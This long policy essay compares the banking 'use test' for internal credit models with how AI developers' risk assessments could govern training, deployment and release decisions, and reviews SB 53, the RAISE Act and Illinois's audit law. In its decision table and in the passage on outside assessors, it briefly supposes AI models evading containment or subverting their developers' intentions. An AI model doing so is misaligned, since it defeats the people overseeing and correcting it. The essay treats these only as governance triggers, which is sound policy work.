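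The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. According to the ECB (2025), about 60% of these banks' risk-weighted amounts for credit risk came from internal models in June 2024. That share comes to roughly €3.7 trillion, which requires about €300 billion of capital at the 8% minimum.

The ECB's guide to internal models sets out how the ECB understands the law and intends to apply it. The July 2025 revision dealt with machine learning, definitions of default, the estimation of PDs and losses, and the responsibilities of senior managers and the board when a bank submits a model for approval. The ECB did not list the use test among the main changes. Management Solutions, a consultancy, reports stronger expectations on the use test in one area, counterparty credit risk, which is the risk that the other party to a trade fails to pay. The same firm's *Updates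 to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* describes the June 2026 amendment as a one-off. The amendment removed the material on credit conversion factors, which banks use to estimate how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw.

The guide also carries less legal weight than the regulation. According to Mondaq's *ECB-SSM Redraws The Boundary Between Prudential Rules And Supervisory Expectations*, the ECB stated in June 2026 that its supervisory expectations are not binding and that departing from its guidance should not automatically lead to supervisory action. An examiner who finds that a bank ignores its ratings therefore has to rely on the law rather than the guide.

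The ECB is also changing when it examines banks' internal models. Bentzien (2026), in *EZB stellt auf Ex-post-Prüfung interner Modelle von Banken um*, reports that the ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, and that applications from banks triggered more than nine in ten of them. Until now, a bank generally had to wait for such an investigation before making a material change to a credit-risk model. From 1 October 2026, it can start using the changed model soon after filing a complete application, if its internal control function credibly confirms that the model meets the rules. The ECB can still require the old procedure in sensitive cases.

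If the change would lower risk weights, the ECB limits the capital saving until it has examined the model on site. Meanwhile, the bank uses the estimates in its decisions without getting their full capital benefit, much as it does under the experience test. The disadvantage is that a material change no longer automatically triggers an on-site inspection.

### A natural experiment in Germany

None of these documents can show whether banks believed the default probabilities they reported. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) studied this question in *The limits of model-based regulation*, using German loan data. The way Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 gave them an unusually good comparison.

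Banks had to move their loans to the IRB approach one portfolio at a time, after the supervisor had approved the rating models for each portfolio. As Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) explain in a fuller manuscript with the same title, a bank first had to show that it had used the models internally for at least three years. Every portfolio on the IRB approach had therefore passed a German version of the experience test, under rules that predated the 2022 regulation.

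The same banks had other portfolios still waiting for approval. They reported PDs for these too, but the standardised approach determined the capital requirement, so a low PD did not yet reduce it. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare PDs that affected capital with PDs that did not, often within the same bank.

Their data came from the German central bank's credit register, which covers loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the IRB approach, mostly the largest ones. For 2008 to 2012, these banks supplied about 238,000 yearly observations of IRB loans and 59,000 of loans in waiting portfolios. Each observation combines all of a bank's loans to one firm. The researchers compared each PD with whether the firm defaulted during the following year.

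| Year | Waiting portfolios: average PD | Waiting portfolios: default rate | IRB portfolios: average PD | IRB portfolios: default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.65% | 2.57% | 1.53% | 3.05% |
| 2009 | 2.92% | 2.48% | 1.93% | 2.89% |
| 2010 | 2.64% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 2.30% |
| 2011 | 2.39% | 1.88% | 1.74% | 2.51% |
| 2012 | 2.37% | 1.93% | 1.60% | 2.13% |

The estimated default probabilities were too low in every year for the IRB portfolios, but slightly or clearly too high for the waiting portfolios. The recession of 2008 and 2009 probably does not fully explain the IRB underestimates, because the waiting portfolios went through the same recession and the IRB gap persisted after the economy recovered.

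The published figures changed somewhat between versions. The 2016 working paper put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. In the 2021 manuscript, it averages about 0.8 points but ranges from 0.3 in 2010 to 1.5 in 2008. In the abstract of the *Journal of Finance* version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) still conclude that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more where they gained more from it. The abstract no longer gives the 0.5 to 1 point range, and it doesn't mention interest rates, which the 2021 manuscript still treats as important evidence.

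### Two banks, one borrower

The averages may have hidden differences between the borrowers in the two kinds of portfolio. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan in an IRB portfolio and the other in a waiting portfolio. German loan contracts usually contain cross-default clauses, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on all of them, so both banks were estimating the same probability of default.

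The PD for the IRB loan was 22% to 29% lower. If the bank with nothing to gain from a low PD reported 0.50%, the IRB bank would typically have reported 0.36% to 0.39%. For a loan with the sample's median PD of 0.38%, correcting a gap of this size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The understatement was also largest at very low PDs, where the capital formula is steepest and a small reduction saves the most capital. In the quarter of IRB loans with the lowest PDs, the banks reported an average PD of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. In the quarter with the highest PDs, defaults were only 1.2 times the forecast. Banks with less capital, and banks that depended more on lending for their income, reported lower PDs than other banks did for the same firm.

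Behn and colleagues estimated that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of their IRB loans, or 76% more than the reported PDs required.

The researchers found that the extra understatement came from new lending. The PDs of existing borrowers did not fall significantly when their portfolio moved to the IRB approach. But PDs on IRB loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than PDs on IRB loans made in the year before it. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind in the waiting portfolios.

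A sudden fall in existing borrowers' PDs would have attracted attention, but a new borrower has no earlier PD in the bank's files to compare. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have had less reason to record unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a firm's managers. An override log can't capture such an omission, and a committee's minutes wouldn't show it either, because the committee would see only the favourable rating.

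The IRB models also ranked borrowers well by likelihood of default, and better than the models for the waiting portfolios did, but the PDs they attached were too low. The capital formula requires accurate PDs, but many of the uses that supervisors check depend mainly on the ranking. For example, if a junior officer may approve loans in the top five grades, the rule works the same way whether the fifth grade has a PD of 1% or 0.5%. This helps explain how a bank could rely on its grades every day, and pass an inspection honestly, while nothing in those uses corrects the level of its PDs.

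### Doubts about intent

Behn and colleagues consider several explanations that involve no intent to deceive, and they do not claim that the banks committed fraud. The best of these explanations is a version of the winner's curse. Suppose five banks honestly estimate a firm's PD. The bank with the lowest estimate offers the best terms and gets the loan, so only its estimate enters the data. Reported PDs for new loans will then tend to be too low, even if each bank's estimates are right on average. This would fit the finding that new lending caused much of the problem.

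Another possibility is that supervisors made banks keep approved models that no longer fitted. If this were the main cause, banks with more freedom should have done better. The evidence is mixed. Under the advanced approach, which gives banks more freedom, risk weights were lower and actual losses higher than under the foundation approach. But for PDs alone, banks understated risk more under the foundation approach in the last three years of the sample.

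Some parts of the data showed little or no understatement, and among loans from the best-capitalised banks the effect reversed. Larger banks reported somewhat higher PDs for the same firm than smaller IRB banks did, which does not fit a simple account of powerful banks manipulating their supervisors. The results suggest that understatement varies with banks' incentives, so they do not show that every bank with an internal model understates its risk.

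Behn and colleagues say three other studies confirm their findings in different settings: Plosser and Santos's *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models* (2014); Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng's *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (2017); and Berg and Koziol's *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings* (2017).

### What prices can add

The researchers' main reason for thinking the banks knew about the risk is the interest they charged. The average rate was 8.8% on IRB loans and 7.9% on loans in waiting portfolios. For the same firm in the same year, the rate was 1 to 2 percentage points higher on the IRB loan, even though the bank making that loan reported a lower PD.

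This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the evidence on PDs. The credit register did not contain interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from firms' total interest payments and changes in each loan's balance. They could do this for only 1,677 observations in the same-firm comparison, against more than 50,000 for PDs.

The price gap is also too large for the PDs to explain. If a firm's true PD is 2%, a bank that understates it by 22% to 29% reports between 1.42% and 1.56%. With a loss given default of 45%, the missing expected loss equals only 0.20 to 0.26 percentage points of interest a year. Most of a gap of 1 to 2 points must therefore have some other cause, such as a longer loan, a lower claim on the firm's assets or a customer with few alternatives. The researchers controlled for the amount of collateral, loan size and the firm's dependence on one bank, but probably could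 not control for everything. Still, if a bank really believed its borrower was safer than other banks thought, we would not expect it to charge that borrower more.

Loan prices are still useful evidence, because a bank can write a false estimate in its minutes at no cost, but it loses income on every loan it prices using that estimate.

Suppose a bank charges a customer 4.5% a year on a loan. Raising the money costs 2.5%, administration costs 0.6%, and shareholders need 0.6% for the capital behind the loan. The remaining 0.8% covers expected losses, which implies a probability of default (PD) of 2% if the loss given default is 40%. If the bank has reported a PD of 1%, expected losses explain only 0.4% of the charge, and its supervisor can ask why the bank charges the other 0.4%.

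A bank may have a good reason to charge a high price on a loan it rates as low-risk. The loan may run for several years, during which the risk is likely to rise, or the bank may have little competition. A single price therefore proves very little. But a supervisor who compares many loans can look for a pattern, since costs that affect all of them cancel out. In the German case, the revealing pattern would be higher prices and lower estimated probabilities of default (PDs) in exactly those portfolios where low PDs reduce the capital the bank must hold.

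According to Behn and colleagues, supervisors did not see the interest rates on loan contracts. They also examined one model at a time, so they had much less data than the researchers, who pooled data from all the banks. Even if supervisors had read all the minutes carefully and correctly concluded that a bank used its ratings, they would have had no way to detect the understatement.

Charging a high interest rate does not make up for missing capital, either. The extra interest could absorb some losses if the bank kept it, but the IRB banks paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders during the sample period. The banks that stayed on the standardised approach retained all their earnings and raised more capital. Behn and colleagues cite Meiselman, Nagel and Purnanandam's *Judging banks' risk by the profits they report* (2018), which found that banks with high accounting profits tended to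 be more exposed to severe losses in a crisis, especially if they paid the profits out as dividends.

### Later limits on internal models

In 2017, the ECB began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. Regulators also decided that better inspections were not enough, and in the same year the Basel Committee completed reforms, part of Basel III, that reduced what a bank could gain from a low estimate. The Committee specified more closely how banks should estimate their inputs and raised the minimum PD for loans to companies from 0.03% to 0.05%. It also introduced an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. The EU has since written the revised framework into law.

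The higher minimum PD would have made little difference to the German results. The safest quarter of loans already had an average reported PD of 0.06%, just above the new minimum, but their default rate was almost nine times as high.

The output floor is more substantial. A rough estimate of its effect is possible from Behn and colleagues' figures for the unsecured part of the IRB loans, which totalled about €1,003 billion. At the time, the standardised approach gave companies without an outside credit rating a risk weight of 100%, so the capital requirement for loans to them was a flat 8%.

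| Basis of the calculation | Capital required |
|---|---|
| PDs the banks reported | €45.6 billion |
| Output floor, at 72.5% of the flat charge | €58.2 billion |
| Flat charge of 8% | €80.2 billion |
| Actual default rates | €80.3 billion |

On these numbers, the floor would have added €12.6 billion, a little over a third of the shortfall. The estimate treats all 45 banks as one and ignores their other assets. The real floor applies to each bank's total, so some banks would have had to add more and others nothing.

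The last two rows show that if the banks' PDs had matched the defaults that followed, the formula would have required about as much capital for these loans as the flat charge did. Almost all of the capital reduction on the unsecured lending came from PDs that turned out to be too low. However, the years from 2008 to 2012 were unusual, and the results might have been better in a calmer period.

The Committee kept the use test alongside these limits. Unlike the test, the limits do not depend on what anyone at the bank believes or does with a rating. They also apply equally to honest and dishonest estimates, so a bank with unusually safe borrowers may have to hold more capital than its accurate PDs justify. A bank already at the output floor saves no capital by reporting lower PDs, but a bank above it can still reduce its requirement by understating risk until it reaches the floor.

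## Which decisions at an AI developer a risk assessment should govern

Paragraph 444 lists the functions in which a bank's ratings must play an essential role. An AI developer doesn't approve loans, so anyone adapting the use test must first decide which of the developer's decisions it should cover and what an essential role in them would be. The influence that Hong Kong requires is too weak a standard here. The assessment should govern the decision, meaning that under a rule set beforehand, a different result would have led to a different decision.

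### Earlier borrowings from banking

Several writers have borrowed from bank regulation for AI, but none appears to have applied the use test to AI developers by name. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, starts from the same problem, that "discovering a risk is not tantamount to acting on it". Mehta adapts six parts of Basel III, including capital buffers and disclosure rules, to the models that developers use internally. In place of risk-weighted assets there is a score called effective compute-at-risk:

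score = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A measures how autonomously the model can act, and R measures how far its effects could spread, both on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the rest of the industry. For example, a hypothetical model with C = 100 and A = 0.8 would score 4 in a small internal trial (R = 0.05) and 48 after a wide release (R = 0.6). A higher score would bring tighter network isolation, limits on tools, a slower rollout and more independent audits.

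This would give AI developers something like the capital formula that banks have. Mehta expects developers to game it, as banks gamed theirs, and proposes standard tables for scoring A and R, outside audits, and publication of both the developer's own score and the standardised one. These remedies resemble the output floor more than the use test, because the score would determine the controls whatever the company believed, and nobody would check whether its managers relied on the score.

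Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes a model based on bank supervision rather than the formula. Government staff would read internal documents, attend meetings and question employees, and could delay a deployment if they found a serious risk. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on this work, describes how the US Federal Reserve mainly assesses a bank's process for managing risk and leaves the risks themselves to the bank. Its supervisors ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" This is close to applying a use test through conversation, but the essay doesn't specify which decisions the question should cover or which answers would be unacceptable.

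A government could also regulate AI the way it regulates aviation, either instead of following the banking model or alongside it. Amodei proposed in June 2026 that AI regulation should follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. An aviation regulator judges for itself whether a design is safe enough, whereas under a use test the company makes the decision and the examiner checks what it was based on.

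### Seven decisions

The assignments in the right-hand column are proposals, and a small developer might combine some of the roles.

| Decision | Result that should bear on it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a training run | The model is approaching a threshold or has tried to get past its containment | A safety lead can stop the run; the chief executive approves a restart |
| Internal deployment | How the model behaves with real tools, and whether monitoring would catch misbehaviour | An executive outside the team that wants to use the model |
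| Public release | Whether the model has reached a threshold, and whether the safeguards suffice | A release committee, with board approval above a threshold |
| Access tiers | Which abilities are dangerous, and in whose hands | The release committee |
| Strength of safeguards | How often testers get past them, and how much harm that would allow | The head of safeguards, whom product managers cannot overrule |
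| Security spending | What a thief could do with the weights, and which attackers could steal them | The chief executive and board, when they set the budget |
| Restriction or withdrawal after release | Incidents, and abilities that earlier tests missed | A safety officer on duty can restrict access; the release committee restores it |

Basel II requires someone who does not directly gain from a loan to complete or approve its rating, and the same principle applies here. The table also makes it easier to stop than to resume. If a safety lead halts a training run by mistake, the company loses some days of computing, but a mistaken restart could be much worse.

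A risk assessment should govern decisions about training, even though nobody outside the company can use the model yet. Leicht, in *Send Them In*, argues that many of the gravest risks come from choices about how to set up a training run, so the critical moment for a government to intervene may come long before deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. The assessment also needs to govern restarts, or managers can end a pause when they lose patience. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, reports that OpenAI restarted on 1 October 2026 after adding safeguards. To show that an assessment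 governed the restart, the company would need to have specified those safeguards, or a standard for them, before it wanted to resume.

Internal deployment needs its own decision because it can begin well before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A single approval at the start is not enough, because assessments made at one point in time miss the continuous changes in internal systems (Kwon and Casper, 2026). A developer that connects a model to its code repository in March and lets it start other agents in April has made two decisions, and the March assessment may not cover the second.

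Developers should decide on release, access tiers and safeguards together, since each can partly substitute for the others. If a test finds that a model could help a novice break into a hospital's network, the developer can train it to refuse more requests, offer the relevant abilities only to vetted users, or delay the release. A sensible rule would require narrower access when safeguards are weaker. If separate teams make these decisions independently, each can assume that another has dealt with the problem. Safeguards are also expensive to run. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Such expense gives a company a reason to weaken safeguards once public attention has moved on, so it should need a new assessment before doing so.

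A company has to spend on security before tests show that a model needs it, because it cannot hire a security team and rebuild its data centres in the week between an alarming test result and a planned launch. Its forecast of what the next model will be able to do must therefore govern the security budget. The budget is also useful evidence of what managers believe. A company that privately expects its next model to be very dangerous if stolen has good reason to pay to protect it, whatever it publishes.

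After release, a developer can still restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published for download. The risk assessment for an open release therefore has to be good enough to make up for the developer's inability to withdraw the model later.

Some of these decisions matter more than others. The Basel Committee lets a bank make up for using its risk estimates too little in one process by using them more in others. A developer shouldn't be able to offset a release its assessment didn't govern by having the assessment govern refusal settings. Training, internal deployment and public release each expose people to the model in a new way, so the assessment should have to govern all three.

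### Five questions for each decision

An examiner can apply the standard by asking the following about any decision in the table:

1. Did the assessment precede the decision?
2. Had the developer already fixed the rule linking the result to an action?
3. Would some plausible result have changed the decision?
4. Did the decision-makers rely on the same evidence and estimates that the developer published?
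5. Did the developer record and justify any departure, and did someone at the right level approve it?

A rating can't affect a loan that the bank has already agreed to make, so EU supervisors check committee minutes to see whether the committee discussed the rating before it decided. It is harder to tell when an AI developer decided to release a model. The release committee may vote the day before launch, but that vote is a formality if the company promised customers the launch date months ago and has already reserved the computing capacity.

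An assessment that comes before a release decision may still not govern it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposed US framework under which CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a deployment, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

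A bank can fix a rule beforehand by setting a cut-off grade for loans, or by limiting how much a junior officer may lend to borrowers in each grade. An AI developer can do so by setting a threshold and stating what it will do if the threshold is crossed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. Its example is Anthropic's statement in its policy that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. Anthropic could instead specify when it must consult outside experts.

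The rule also has to hold after the test result is known. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks. A rewrite is not proof of bad faith, because a developer can learn from a test that its old rule was poor. But an examiner should judge the decision by the version in force when testing began, and treat any later change as a departure that needs its own justification.

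EU supervisors study rejected loan applications because a rejection shows that a rating can stop a loan. A developer that has never held back a model has no equivalent cases, perhaps only because its models were safe. An examiner can instead ask about the results that the company's staff thought possible. Suppose they gave a model a 25% chance of reaching the threshold for delaying or restricting its launch. If the company would have followed its rule, it faced a 25% chance of a delayed or restricted launch, and someone should have planned for that. If nobody expected any model to reach the threshold, no plausible result could have changed the decision.

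Comparisons with competitors can have the same effect. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's Risk Reports assess marginal as well as overall risk. Marginal risk is roughly what a model adds to existing danger, including danger from other companies' models. If a developer considers only marginal risk, a rival's release of a similar model could make almost any test result irrelevant to the developer's own release decision.

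The fourth question is about what banks would call a separate internal estimate. Some differences between the internal and public assessments are legitimate here too. A developer may have to leave details out of a public report, such as the exact method by which testers got past a safeguard. This is acceptable if the conclusion stays the same, but not if the release committee reads that the safeguards are fragile while the public reads that they are robust.

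The two accounts must also describe the same system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop of 22 experts, covers AI systems rather than models alone, because the risk also depends on tools and interfaces. If a developer publishes tests of a bare model but its committee approves a version that can browse the web and run code, the committee did not base its decision on the published evidence.

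The EU's distinction between overrides and exceptions is useful for describing departures from a risk assessment. If a manager objects to a "high" finding and staff change it to "moderate", that is an override. If the finding stays "high" and the chief executive releases the model anyway, that is an exception. Either could be right, but as at a bank, an override can hide the departure unless the developer keeps the earlier version of the assessment.

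The concept of "effective challenge" can help decide who should approve a departure. It requires people with the competence to find flaws, an incentive to look for them, and enough influence to get something done. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which applies banking ideas to the AI agents that financial firms use, takes the concept from US guidance of 2011. Regulators have since replaced that guidance, as *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) notes, but the concept is still useful. Board members may have the influence but little idea what a test measured, so their approval is worth more if the safety researchers who made the finding, who may have no influence of their own, can put their case to the board directly. GovAI describes a broadly similar arrangement at Anthropic, which needs approval from its board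 and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk.

### Two developers with the same report

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, release identical models on 1 June with identical system cards. In each card, the developer reports a score of 34% on a test of cyberattacks, below the threshold of 50%, and concludes that the safeguards are sufficient.

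In February, Alder's managers wrote down what they would do at each score. If the model scored 50% or more, only vetted security firms would get its cyber tools. If it scored 75% or more, nobody outside Alder would get the model until the safeguards improved. Alder's customer contracts allowed for a delay. Its testers finished in April, after a long argument with the product team about whether to give the model more attempts at each task, which could have raised the score and restricted or delayed the launch. The release committee met a week later.

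In January, Birch's chief executive chose 1 June as the release date and promised it to customers. Birch says in its framework only that test results will "inform" the release. The testers finished in mid-May and wrote the card the following week. They did not argue with the product team, because the release did not depend on the score.

| Score on the test | What Alder would have done | What Birch would have done |
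|---|---|---|
| 34%, the actual result | Full release on 1 June | Full release on 1 June |
| 55% | Release on 1 June, with cyber tools for vetted firms only | Full release on 1 June |
| 80% | No release until the safeguards improved | Full release on 1 June, with a longer section on safeguards |

The public can observe only the case in the 34% row, where the two companies behave identically. An examiner could distinguish them by reading documents written before the tests: Alder's February rule, its contracts and its plans for a delay. Interviews would also help, because Alder's product managers would remember the argument.

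Birch's model is no more dangerous than Alder's, and this release harmed nobody. The difference between the two developers would matter for the next model. If that model scored 55%, outsiders could learn that Birch's assessments governed none of its decisions, but only after Birch had given everyone the cyber tools.

### Use, accuracy and compliance

Birch's card was accurate. Its testers measured the score correctly and the safeguards were good enough, but the assessment had no effect on the release. The German banks did use their ratings, but their estimates of the probability of default (PD) were too low. The Basel Committee calls the use test a "necessary supplement" to validation, and a bank has to do both.

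Much of the new outside scrutiny of AI developers concerns whether their claims are accurate. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine, among others, the claims that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that no model has attempted this during internal use. These claims matter, but Apollo could confirm all of them without learning whether OpenAI would have stopped if one had been false.

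A developer can report risks candidly without letting the report govern its decisions. GovAI notes that Anthropic can use a Risk Report to signal that it considers industry-level risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Such a warning might be accurate and valuable to the public. Whether the assessment governed the decision would depend on the rule Anthropic had set for that case, and on whether an even worse finding would have stopped the company from proceeding.

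Birch also complied with its framework, because the word "inform" committed it to so little. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. They warn that vague commitments can turn compliance reviews into box-ticking. Birch would fail a use test, because that test checks whether the assessment's result affects the decision, however the framework is worded.

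A developer can also break its framework and still pass the use test. Suppose Alder has promised to publish its full report within 30 days of a release and takes 40. It has failed to comply, but if its score had been 55% and it had withheld the cyber tools as its rule required, the assessment would still have governed the release. A developer can also pass the test by following a bad rule. If Alder's 50% threshold is far too high to be safe, only an adequacy review will reveal that.

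### What does not carry over from lending

A bank turns down enough weak applicants to tell from its refusal rate whether a cut-off works, but an AI developer often makes too few releases a year for such a rate to mean much. Releases also vary more than loans to medium-sized companies, which are similar enough for a grade to mean much the same thing over several months. A threshold written for a model that answers questions may not suit one that works for days alongside hundreds of copies of itself. Developers will therefore have legitimate reasons to depart from their rules more often than banks do, which makes the approval of departures more important and also easier to abuse.

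Evidence about AI risk is often qualitative, and no formula converts one team's "low" into another's "moderate" the way a supervisor can convert a one-year probability of default into a five-year one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that the probabilistic methods of other safety-critical industries have limited use for frontier AI. This makes the fourth question harder to answer, but a developer can still set fixed rules that don't require probabilities. For example, it can commit in advance not to release a model if two out of three outside teams obtain working attack instructions from it.

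Mehta lists further limits to the comparison with Basel. AI capability does not appear on a balance sheet that an auditor could check, and no market continuously reprices a developer's risk. AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters, while credit cycles take years. A three-year experience requirement would outlast several generations of models, so a developer's record would have to concern how it makes decisions, not how long it has used a particular test. AI also has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend in an emergency after safeguards fail.

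Banks and developers also have different incentives. A bank that acts on too low a PD loses its own money, whereas a developer that underestimates misuse may gain customers while others suffer most of the harm. The developer's staff will still argue about a test that can delay a launch, as Alder's did, but the product team will mostly argue for a lower score. Internal use alone therefore puts less pressure on a developer than on a bank to be accurate, so a developer's assessment needs more outside checking.

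Because an AI developer makes few release decisions, an examiner could read everything the company wrote about each one, whereas a bank examiner can read only a sample of the loan files.

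## What laws and company frameworks already require

Several governments now regulate how AI developers assess severe risks, and most large developers have also written rules for themselves. None of the laws and policies described here contains a use test by name. The duties they place on a developer are of three kinds:

- A duty to publish means the developer must disclose its assessment to the public or to an authority.
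- A duty to consider means it must look at the assessment when it makes a decision.
- A duty to act means it must do something definite, such as delay a release, if the assessment has a certain result.

Only a duty to act on an assessment can make it govern a release decision. Birch, the invented developer that promised customers a release date before it had any test results, could publish and consider its assessment without changing its plans.

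### California's review clause

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

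California requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which it calls a frontier AI framework. The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds and how it applies mitigations based on the results of its assessments. Another of the ten, the closest California comes to a use test, is how the developer reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company.

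This is a fairly weak duty to consider the assessment. The legislature did not specify who must carry out the review or what result should stop a release. Birch could write in its framework that the chief executive reads the assessment before every launch. It would then comply even if the chief executive read it the evening before a launch that Birch had announced in January.

The duty to act arises indirectly, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. If Alder, Birch's more careful competitor, writes in its framework that it will withhold its cyber tools at a score of 50%, that promise becomes a legal obligation. Birch promised only that results would "inform" the release, so its framework contains very little that it could violate. The law therefore requires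 more of companies that word their frameworks more firmly. The penalty is also small, since $1 million is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large.

The deadlines also give a developer leeway. It must publish a summary of its assessments by the time it releases a model, so publication doesn't show that the assessment came before the decision to release. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a model crosses a threshold on 1 March, the developer raises the threshold on 5 March, and it releases the model on 10 March. The public may not see the new threshold, or the reasons for it, until 4 April. The law doesn't specify which version of the framework applies to a model the developer has already tested.

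An examiner might get more help from the provision that bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could violate this provision by telling the public that its assessment determined a release date when its internal emails show the opposite, even if its framework contained no commitment about release decisions.

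SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. Such an employee may be the only person able to report that a release committee never opened the assessment.

An earlier draft of California's law would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law requires none. Later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

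### The ban New York gave up

New York's legislature originally included a duty to act in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the National Law Review, the version it passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage.

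The ban never took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes into law in March 2026. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, replaces the original article with one that closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

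The original ban would not have been a use test, because a company that ignored its own tests but happened to release a safe model would have complied. But a court would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, and a developer that expected this would have had a good reason to take its own assessment seriously. The amended act gives developers much less reason to do so.

New York kept California's clause about reviewing assessments as part of the decision to deploy, but changed the wording around it slightly. A New York developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, whereas a California developer must describe how it "approaches" them. New York's wording may help the attorney general argue that generalities are not enough. The maximum penalty is also higher for repeat offenders, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

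New York also made a new office within its Department of Financial Services responsible for the law. The department supervises the state's banks and insurers, so the office's staff will have colleagues experienced in examining how firms manage risk. The act also gives the office authority to make rules, but it is doubtful that the office could use this authority to impose a duty to act that the legislature had just removed.

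### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the review clause almost word for word. Large developers must have a framework from 1 January 2028. From the same date, or 90 days after first qualifying as large if that is later, they must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

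The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must employ or contract with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

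In the report, the auditor must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements
- any material deviations, with an explanation and the rationale for each
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior staff to implement them
- the method of the audit and the information the auditor reviewed

A bank examiner would recognise much of this. The record of deviations resembles a log of overrides and exceptions. An auditor checking whether senior staff are "empowered" could ask whether a safety lead has ever stopped anything. The auditor could also compare the date of an assessment with the date the company reserved its launch capacity.

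However, an audit can't turn a vague promise into a rule, though it does make a firm promise more credible. The auditor mainly checks compliance, so Birch would pass if its chief executive had read the assessment, as its framework required.

The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety, and must send the state a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks its framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

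### The EU's code and the White House accord

The EU regulates the same companies under its AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly those that could cause serious harm across the EU. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice or in other ways. The Code is voluntary, according to a statement by the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

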